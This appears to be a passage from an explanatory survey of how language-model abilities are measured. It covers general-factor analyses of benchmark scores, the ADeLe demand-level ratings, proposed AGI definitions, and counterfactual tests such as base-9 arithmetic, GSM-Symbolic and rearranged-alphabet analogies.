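The formula assumes a single dimension by giving each model one value, C, so the index can't reveal a second dimension. One value per model predicts most scores well, but it hides differences in strengths. For example, a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very good in its field. Epoch AI now also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, so a model might have 160 for mathematics and 155 overall.

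### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for the common dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

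A shared general ability and a set of unrelated skills can produce the same scores. Suppose that every 10 points on a test cost $1 million in training data, and that this data doesn't improve scores on any other test. Four developers have budgets of $6 million, $12 million, $18 million and $24 million, and each splits its budget equally between algebra, history and the causal quiz. Their models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on all three. A single dimension accounts for 100% of the variance in these scores, even though the three skills are unrelated.

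AI systems have shown both narrow skill and broad ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo played go better than any human but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict ordinary web text began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

Epoch AI used a principal component analysis of the data behind the index to examine what remained after removing the common dimension. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and some of the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

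Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps, but its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is some evidence for the contingent world, because if there were only one ability to improve, the coding work should have raised the mathematics scores just as much. Epoch AI calls the evidence weak. Many models had no scores on many of the tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from models that had similar scores on other tests, which probably makes the tests look more alike than they are.

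More correlations of this kind won't settle which explanation is right, because the two differ in what they predict when a developer changes its training. If a developer spends its entire budget on algebra, history scores should rise under the deep explanation and stay the same under the contingent one. Testing this takes training experiments. Epoch AI suggests a cheaper check, finding an unusual test that no model has trained on and seeing whether its scores follow the common dimension. But outsiders don't know what models trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. The tests that become well known are also often the ones that the best models fail, which would bias the result.

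Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for over a century. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores would correlate even without a general intelligence if each test drew on many small processes and the tests shared some of them. More recent theories hold that abilities correlate because they help each other develop, as when reading well makes it easier to learn history. On either view, the general factor, g, is a fair summary of the scores but doesn't cause them.

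### Dependence on the models and the tests

Suppose a fifth model joins the invented table, with 90 in algebra, 30 in history and 60 on the causal quiz. The correlation between algebra and history drops from 0.90 to 0.44, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 97% to 80%, even though the other four models haven't changed. A general factor therefore describes a particular group of models, and adding a few specialized models can weaken it a lot.

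Researchers studying people can at least try to draw a random sample from a population. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in this sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the available models change so quickly that a factor found one year may be gone the next.

The choice of tests matters as much. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models an image-based version of Raven's matrices, an old intelligence test that involves working out the missing shape in a grid. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, one of ARC Prize's puzzle tests. The second figure comes from just six models. Still, if benchmark collections included several visual puzzles of this kind, a second factor might well appear.

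Factor analysis can detect only abilities in which models differ. A test on which every model scores 95%, or every model scores zero, contributes almost nothing to the correlations. Krakauer notes that benchmarks become useless for this purpose once the leading models approach the maximum score. If all models were equally good at causal reasoning, their scores on causal questions would differ only for other reasons, such as how well they handle long texts, and the analysis would detect those instead. So the absence of a factor for an ability isn't evidence that models lack it.

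### Model size as a common cause

Larger models tend to do better at most things, so the general factor may be little more than a measure of size. Kearns tested this idea on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which early language models did no better than the average human. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size, also scored higher on this factor.

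Kearns then built the *structured capabilities model*, which differs from ordinary factor analysis by letting each capability depend on the logarithm of a language model's size and by relating capabilities to scores with an S-shaped curve that allows for lucky guesses. With these changes, no single factor dominated any longer, and the three largest made up 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by model size.

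His other results don't support this conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve broke up the dominant factor and size had little effect. Size doesn't explain most of the agreement between tasks either. When Kearns adjusted each task's scores for size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about as high as the correlations between human tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count correlates at 0.54 with the general factor, so a linear relationship with size accounts for less than a third of the factor's variance.

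A factor that followed model size exactly could still be a real ability. Cars with bigger engines are usually faster, and speed is still a real property of cars. Size may raise scores by giving models a broad ability, by letting them store more facts about each subject, or both, and a correlation with size doesn't show which.

A practical advantage of the structured model is that it predicted scores more accurately than a method based on principal components, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it from the other 18 tasks. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for the other method.

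### Adding people to the scale

In 2026 an extension of the Epoch index replaced the single capability with four and added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. A single scale had trouble fitting both humans and models because the order of difficulty differs between them. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern.

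The researchers named the four dimensions after the tests that dominated them: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks carried out by agents, and older question-answering tests. On the scientific dimension, the best models outscored every human group, including the committees of experts. On the puzzle dimension, they probably beat the average person but not the experts. Four dimensions also predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than one dimension did.

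But the data alone didn't determine these dimensions. The scores filled only 6% of the table, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of dimensions until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at everything and that a new release usually improves on its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The question-answering dimension probably reflects models' release dates more than their abilities, since no recent model had taken the tests that define it.

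### Whether causal reasoning or foresight forms a factor

None of these analyses found a separate factor for causal reasoning or foresight, and most couldn't have, because they included no dedicated test of either. Neither Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks nor Ilić and Gignac's 12 include one. Krakauer's main results come from five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics, programming and science.

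Kearns's data include one causal test, a set of 187 two-option questions called "Causal judgement". It ended up on the same factor as a test of sarcasm and one about humorous changes to names, and Kearns suggests that all three need a feel for meaning. The result is weak evidence on whether causal reasoning is a distinct ability, because even a perfect test of causal reasoning couldn't have produced a factor by itself. A factor has to link several tests, and whatever sets one test apart from all the others goes into its remainder, along with the noise.

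The third factor in Kearns's structured model, which accounts for 14% of the explained variance, is the closest to a foresight factor. It depends mostly on a task about tracking objects while people swap them and another about working out when somebody was free during the day. Tracking the swaps requires predicting the results of given actions, which is part of planning, but the AI never has to choose the actions. Epoch AI's data include tasks that do require planning, such as building factories in the video game Factorio. These tasks also require programming, and they contribute to the component that separates Claude from other models, so a high score on that component could come from better planning or from more practice at using software.

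A fair study of whether causal reasoning is a separate ability would need causal and planning tests in the same set of formats, given to many models of similar size and age. If scores on the causal tests correlated more strongly with one another than with scores on planning tests in the same format, that would be good evidence for a separate causal ability. To choose such tests, researchers have to know which abilities each question requires, and they can't learn that from total scores.

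## Audits of what benchmark questions demand

Researchers can examine the tests themselves instead of analysing scores. Some have checked how benchmark makers define what they measure and what evidence they offer. Others have rated thousands of questions for how much logic, knowledge or attention each requires.

### How benchmark makers support their claims

Bean, Kearns and colleagues took the first approach in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its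 questions came from, how its makers scored the answers and what they concluded.

Most of the papers (78%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept has many competing definitions or no clear one. About 40% of the benchmarks reused data from existing tests (the review's figures range from 38% to 43%). Only 16% of the papers used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty when comparing models.

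Without an agreed definition, two benchmarks of "reasoning" can measure different things. Reused questions are more likely to be in a model's training data, and they carry over choices made for another purpose. For example, some mathematics contests ban calculators, so problem writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a good score on these problems doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Without statistics, readers can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. If one model gets 72% on a 200-question test and another gets 68%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the 4-point gap could easily arise by chance.

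The review doesn't show that any particular score is misleading. A benchmark may still measure arithmetic well even if its makers ran no statistical test, and following every recommendation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures the right thing. The percentages also depend on judgment. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the chance-corrected agreement between the two experts averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences.

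Judging a particular score requires looking at the questions. Bean and colleagues do this briefly for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Its makers attribute the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer could reflect a weakness in either. Bean and colleagues recommend rating each problem for how much of each skill it requires.

### Rating questions on 18 scales

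In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by *demand level*, which is how much of a given ability a question requires, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. They call the resulting collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Zhou and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the paper in *Nature*.

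Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability.

Each scale has a written description and three sample questions for every level. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows if all A are B, some B are C and no C are D might be level 4 for logic and level 0 for modelling minds.

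Rating every question by hand would have been very expensive, so OpenAI's GPT-4o did it, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample of the questions. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83. They then settled on a joint rating for each question, and GPT-4o's agreement with the joint ratings averaged 0.86 and was 0.75 on the worst scale.

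This is good evidence that people and GPT-4o understand the scales in the same way, although this kind of index can overstate agreement on a scale that rarely applies. For example, most of the 20 benchmarks require no modelling of minds, so two raters who answer "0" almost every time will agree closely even if they disagree about the few questions that do require it.

### From answers to an ability profile

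Zhou and colleagues then gave the rated questions to 15 language models and drew a success curve for each model on each scale. To find a model's success rate at level 3 of logic, they used only questions rated 3 on logic and no higher than 3 on any other scale. Otherwise, a model might fail a question because the question required level 5 chemistry, and the failure would count against the model's logic.

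They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's *ability* is the demand level at which its chance of success on the curve is 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer well over half of the questions at level 3 and less than half at level 5.

Unlike an average score, this number doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, that figure would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability score, would stay the same. The ability score also doesn't change when new models come out, whereas the results of a factor analysis depend on which models are in the sample.

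A model's 18 abilities form its *ability profile*, which evaluators can compare with a question's demands. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system will probably fail, and the likely reason is the second ability, where it has level 2 and the question needs level 4. It exceeds the other three demands, but even its large surplus in the third ability doesn't make up for the shortfall in the second.

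The same comparison can explain why one model gets very different scores on tests meant to measure reasoning. A small DeepSeek reasoning model (14 billion parameters) scored 91% on GSM8K, 62% on the easier half of a set of olympiad mathematics problems, 13% on the harder half, and 59% on GPQA. Its abilities in logic and quantitative reasoning are 4.3 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 1 and 2, while the harder olympiad problems require about 4 or 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than even the easier olympiad problems, but a lot of scientific knowledge. This supports the objection that a high GPQA score is weak evidence of graduate-level reasoning. In an article promoting the method, the ADeLe Team concludes that AI can reason, but only up to a point that differs from model to model.

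For strong models, that point is uncertain because the battery has few questions at level 5. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an imaginary result, complete failure at level 20, and gave it as much weight as all the real results together. No questions exist at level 20, so ability estimates above 5 depend heavily on this assumption.

### Which benchmarks measure what they claim

Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to check the benchmarks. They count a benchmark as measuring an ability if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 for that ability and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they cover a range of levels. The benchmark should also have an average demand below 2 for every ability it doesn't claim to measure.

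None of the 20 benchmarks met these standards, and six didn't qualify as measuring any of the 18 scales. The ADeLe Team later charted a validity percentage for each of the other 14. This is the number of scales that a benchmark is both claimed and found to measure, divided by the number it is either claimed or found to measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, came first with 40%. It is claimed to measure five scales and was found to measure two of them, applied and natural science. Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, got 33%, a chemistry benchmark got 25%, and MMLU-Pro and a general mathematics test got 17% each. The remaining nine got 0%.

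TimeQA, one of the nine, turned out to measure mainly everyday knowledge, although its makers say it tests reasoning about the order of events. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only ability that counted as measured was attention, in this case finding the right figures in a long patient record.

A benchmark can score 0% and still require the ability it names. If every question in an exam needed level 3 logic, the average would be 3 and the standard deviation 0, so the exam would fail the check even though nobody could pass it without logic. Such an exam can show whether a model has reached level 3, but not how far the model is above or below that level. The cut-offs of 2 and 1 are also choices, as is the translation of each benchmark's stated aims into the 18 scales. The chart is stronger evidence that benchmarks mix abilities than that nine of them are useless.

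### Long, familiar and guessable questions

A question can be hard or easy for reasons unrelated to the ability it tests. *Volume* measures length, and its level rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. If a model gets 98% of simple additions right, it will pass an exercise that requires ten correct additions about 82% of the time. The exercise is harder than a single addition, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. If the raters gave it a higher level for quantitative reasoning, the model's errors would make its arithmetic look worse than it is.

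*Atypicality* is a rating of how unusual a question is and how unlikely it is to appear on the internet or in textbooks. It is meant to account for contamination. The textbook ice cream riddle would get a low rating and the raft version a higher one, which could explain why a model answers only the first.

Zhou and colleagues also record *unguessability*, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

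These ratings only partly prevent recall from raising the measured ability. The success curve for level 4 logic leaves out questions with an atypicality above 4 but keeps the most familiar ones, which a model may have memorised. GPT-4o estimates familiarity from the question alone, without searching any model's training data, so it may rate a leaked question as new.

### Predicting success on new tasks

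An ability profile gives a rough idea of where a model will fail. For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model. The program uses a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly.

They judged the estimates by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that GPT-4o got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. Using GPT-4o's average accuracy as the estimate for every question would also score 0.5, because it never ranks one question above another.

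| Predictions about | New questions from seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| All 15 models (weighted average) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All 15 models, predicted from the text of the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The last row is for a different method, in which Zhou and colleagues trained a Llama model on the questions themselves. It did equally well on familiar tasks, but its performance fell more on unfamiliar ones. It also took 300 hours of computing for each language model, compared with four seconds for the program that uses demand levels. That program's predicted chances of success were close to the actual rates on average, differing by about four percentage points even on unseen benchmarks.

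Microsoft's web summary of the research, *ADeLe*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predicting whether a model will succeed on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on seen tasks, and AUROC is not the same as accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

"Unseen" here means unseen by the prediction program. The language models may have seen any of these benchmarks in training, because Zhou and colleagues took them from published research. If GPT-4o had memorised many of the familiar questions, the program could detect this from the atypicality ratings and predict GPT-4o's successes very well. The results show that demand ratings carry over to other benchmarks, which makes them useful for choosing a model for a job, but not that the models' abilities carry over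 to tasks unlike those in their training.

### Newer models

The *Nature* version covers the same 15 models as the March 2025 preprint, and OpenAI's o1 is the strongest of them. Microsoft's summary mentions GPT-5 as another model with gains in reasoning but gives no profile of it. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version.

The shortage of very hard questions matters more here than it would for an ordinary leaderboard, because o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues blame the shortage for some of the drop in predictive accuracy on the strongest models. They propose re-rating questions at level 5 or above on a scale from 5 to 10 or more. Without very hard questions, a profile of a late-2026 model would mostly show that it had reached the top of the scales.

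### Two lists of human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from factor analyses of human test scores, and give each one 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored the full 10% for mathematics and 7% for reasoning about new problems, but 0% for storing new long-term memories.

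The definition comes with task descriptions but no fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the questions, but two testers may choose different tests and get different scores for the same model.

The total also depends on how one combines the ten numbers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the human theory doesn't determine how to weight the numbers, how to add them up or how to adapt human tests to machines. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a rule that penalises uneven abilities, which lowers GPT-5's score to about 24%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root, the score would be zero because of the missing memory. The individual numbers are much more informative than the total.

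In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They present Google DeepMind's alternative, a list of ten *faculties*. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (organising behaviour around goals). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

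Burnell and colleagues want a broad set of held-out tests for each faculty. Each test should target one faculty, so that a failure points to that faculty. The tests should vary in format and in difficulty for people, and an independent party should check them. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the system under the same conditions, with access to the same tools. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system beats.

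The 2026 paper contains only imaginary profiles, because tests of this quality don't yet exist for many of the listed abilities. It is also hard to make a test target a single ability. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching and not memory. They propose looking only at what a system can do, leaving open how it does it. Yet they also write that automatic pattern matching wouldn't typically count as reasoning. A correct answer alone isn't enough to tell whether a system used reasoning or pattern matching.

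Neither list, and none of the 18 scales, treats causal reasoning or foresight as an ability of its own:

| | Causal reasoning | Planning | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | No scale | No scale | No scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not listed | One of five parts of reasoning about new problems | Not listed |
| Burnell and colleagues | A kind of commonsense problem solving | An executive function | Not listed |

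These choices affect what a profile can show. Hendrycks and colleagues use "What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete?" as an example of general knowledge. The question is causal, but the category is sensible because most people have seen or heard of a bottle breaking. Working out which part of an unfamiliar machine caused a fault takes a different ability, and their list has no obvious place for it. Burnell and colleagues put causal problems under common sense, along with problems about time, space and everyday physics, so a system could score well in that category and still be poor at working out causes. Hendrycks and colleagues count planning as part of reasoning about new problems, which makes up only 10% of their total score, so a system that couldn't plan could in principle still reach 90%.

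### Whether the rated abilities are distinct

In all three schemes, experts decided in advance which abilities there are. This avoids a weakness of factor analysis, which can't detect an ability that every model has to the same degree. But an ability the experts left out can't be discovered from the data. Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one and little of the other. Abilities that meet this definition may still be impossible to measure separately.

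Successful prediction also doesn't show that the 18 scales divide up ability correctly. Suppose one program uses a question's levels for logic and arithmetic, say 4 and 1, and another uses their sum and difference, 5 and 3. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so a flexible enough program will predict equally well with either, although nobody would call "logic minus arithmetic" an ability. The preprint reports that six of the scales predict about as well as all 18. The *Nature* version seems to contradict this, reporting that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. The ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of abilities isn't very important, as long as researchers then test how well the ratings predict results.

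The ability profiles are better evidence that some of the abilities are distinct. Knowledge was highest in the largest models, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models trained to write out intermediate steps, even small ones with little knowledge. If logic and knowledge were a single ability, no model should be strong in one and weak in the other. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning tests and knowledge tests often rank models alike, but this is less informative because a test labelled "reasoning" may also require a lot of knowledge. The ability to model minds improved along with logic, but that result depends on only about 300 questions.

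The scales also borrow selectively from human psychology. Zhou and colleagues argue that working memory and processing speed are largely uninformative about machines, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give each a tenth of the total score. A deeper problem is that the raters judge what a question requires when solved the way a person would solve it. Counting the letters in "strawberry" would presumably be rated near zero on every scale, yet models have failed at it because of how they receive text.

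Researchers could add a scale for causal reasoning. Level 1 might be naming a familiar cause, and level 4 predicting the effect of an action on an unfamiliar machine described in the question. If adding these ratings to those from the existing scales improved predictions on unseen benchmarks, that would be evidence that causal demands are more than a mixture of logic and knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal. They argue, for instance, that the small DeepSeek model would do much worse on GSM8K if its quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 1. But their data are observations of existing questions, and questions that require more logic also tend to require more abstraction and to be less familiar. In Pearl's terms, they support a claim about an intervention with evidence that is mostly associational. A more direct test would change only one feature of a question and check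 whether the model's answer changes as it should.

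## Familiar problems with their details changed

Researchers can test whether a model depends on familiar details in problems by changing those details, keeping the required reasoning the same, and comparing the model's scores on the original and changed problems. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both.

The sum 27 + 35 has different answers in base 10 and base 9. In ordinary arithmetic, which uses base 10, 7 + 5 makes 12, so we write 2, carry 1 and get 62. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and each carried 1 is worth nine. Since 7 + 5 is one nine with 3 left over, we write 3, carry 1 and get 63. The method differs only in the point at which we carry. A model that gives 62 as its base 9 answer has probably fallen back on the usual rule. Sums such as 23 + 14 can't be used to detect this, because the answer is 37 in both bases.

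Researchers have done the same with other material, for example by renaming the actions in planning problems or the variables in causal questions.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the conventions of 11 tasks and gave both versions to four language models. The strongest was OpenAI's GPT-4, which got these percentages when told to think step by step:

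| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98 | 39 |
| Predicting what a program will output | Lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 88 | 54 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 99 | 83 |

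Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no success with the altered board.

Misunderstanding the instruction to use base 9 can explain only a small part of GPT-4's drop in accuracy. Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 understood the instruction by asking it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 18 is followed by 20. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right.

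GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, and familiarity explains this much better than difficulty does. Programmers sometimes use base 8 and hardly ever use base 9. Base 9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base 10 sums, but if that made them harder, base 8 sums should be harder still. When GPT-4 answered without the instruction to think step by step, it got 82% in base 8 and only 23% in base 9. With the instruction, it got 60% and 39%.

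Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some ability that carried over to new conventions, but often relied on narrow procedures that didn't. They also noted that models that did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the altered ones, so ordinary benchmarks are still informative.

Worked examples also narrowed GPT-4's gap between base 9 and base 10. One example raised its base 9 score from 39% to 48%, and 16 raised it to 88%, compared with almost 100% in base 10. Wu and colleagues doubted that more examples would close the gap, because the gains were levelling off. Still, such a large gain from 16 examples suggests that GPT-4 was not far from having the method.

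A later test, *MatheMagic* (2025), changed the rules of arithmetic and counted how often a model gave the answer that would have been right under the ordinary rules. Qwen2.5 32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, partly adapted to the new rules but still reverted to the old ones more often than chance would explain. Weaker models kept reverting even after many examples. These reversions are better evidence of habit than a low score is, because careless mistakes would rarely produce exactly the old answer.

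### New school problems

GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, has been public since 2021, so many models may have trained on its questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models. They matched the two sets for the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

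They also used people to check whether the new problems matched the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Others tried to pick out one new problem mixed in with four old ones and succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Harder problems therefore can't easily explain a lower score on the new set.

Accuracy fell by up to about eight percentage points on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K questions tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised some of the questions.

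Zhang and colleagues did not conclude that these models only memorise. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model lost six points but still solved more than half of the problems, which it could not have seen before. The results are good evidence that skill at school arithmetic extends beyond memorised questions, but they provide little evidence about broader ability because GSM1k consists of new questions of a known type.

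Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made versions with extra conditions that required more reasoning, and versions with an irrelevant clause. These are the percentages for four of their 25 models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
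|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92 | 88 | 63 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Changing names affected scores less than changing numbers. Even when both changed, the drops were mostly small, and it's unclear how many are real. Each model's original score comes from only 100 questions, and a model that is right 90% of the time will often get 87 or 93 of them by luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. Critics prefer a test that allows for luck in that score, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

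The original score was on the high side for 21 of the 25 models. This is weaker evidence of contamination than it may seem, because all the models answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, nearly every model would do better on them, even without having seen them.

By 2026, even fairly small models scored only slightly lower when the details of familiar problems were changed. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on both the original and changed problems. Their scores were lower on the changed problems by an average of 1.4 points when they wrote out their reasoning and 4.3 points when they answered immediately.

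### Irrelevant clauses

The much larger drops in the last column of the table come from questions like this one. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't matter, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

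Mirzadeh and colleagues then gave some models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, before asking the version that included it. This barely helped the models that did well on the ordinary questions, though a few weaker models improved a lot. The researchers concluded that current models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data.

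The results show a serious weakness, since real problems are full of irrelevant numbers. But the conclusion is too strong. Most of o1-preview's answers were right despite the clause, and it did about as well with two extra conditions as without them. That is hard to explain if it could only copy familiar steps.

Some of the questions are also ambiguous. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60, because giving bread away doesn't change its price. Two OpenAI models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well do the same, assuming the donation must matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give the questions to people, so we don't know how many would.

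An irrelevant clause also makes a question longer and adds another number to track. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controls for these effects by pairing each misleading clause with a harmless one of the same length that uses the same numbers only as description. If a model fails more often with the misleading clause, the cause must be how it interprets the clause. In a related check, adding harmless text to the questions lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so length alone explains very little.

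### The dispute over letter-string analogies

In a letter-string analogy, one string of letters is changed, and the task is to change another string in the same way. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people say that *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 did better on average, and the types of problem that were harder for the students tended to be harder for GPT-3 too. It also did well on number puzzles the researchers had invented for the study. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new problems by analogy, without any training for it.

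Damian Hodel and Jevin West (2023) objected in *Response* that these tests couldn't establish such an ability. When they rearranged the alphabet, GPT-3 did worse.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this experiment with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and printed the new order above each problem. One of their alphabets swaps *b* and *u*, giving … *r s t b v w* …. In this alphabet, replacing the last letter of *q r s t* with the next one gives *q r s b*. A model that answers *q r s u* has used the ordinary alphabet.

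On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped sharply when the alphabet changed. Across all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The difference was smaller on more complicated problems, where people also did badly. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the robustness of human analogy-making.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a rearranged alphabet tests more than analogy. A model already knows the order of the ordinary alphabet, but in a rearranged one it has to work out each letter's position, which requires counting, and language models were known to count badly. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people. When the researchers let it write and run code, which it used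 only to look up the positions of letters, its score rose to about the human level.

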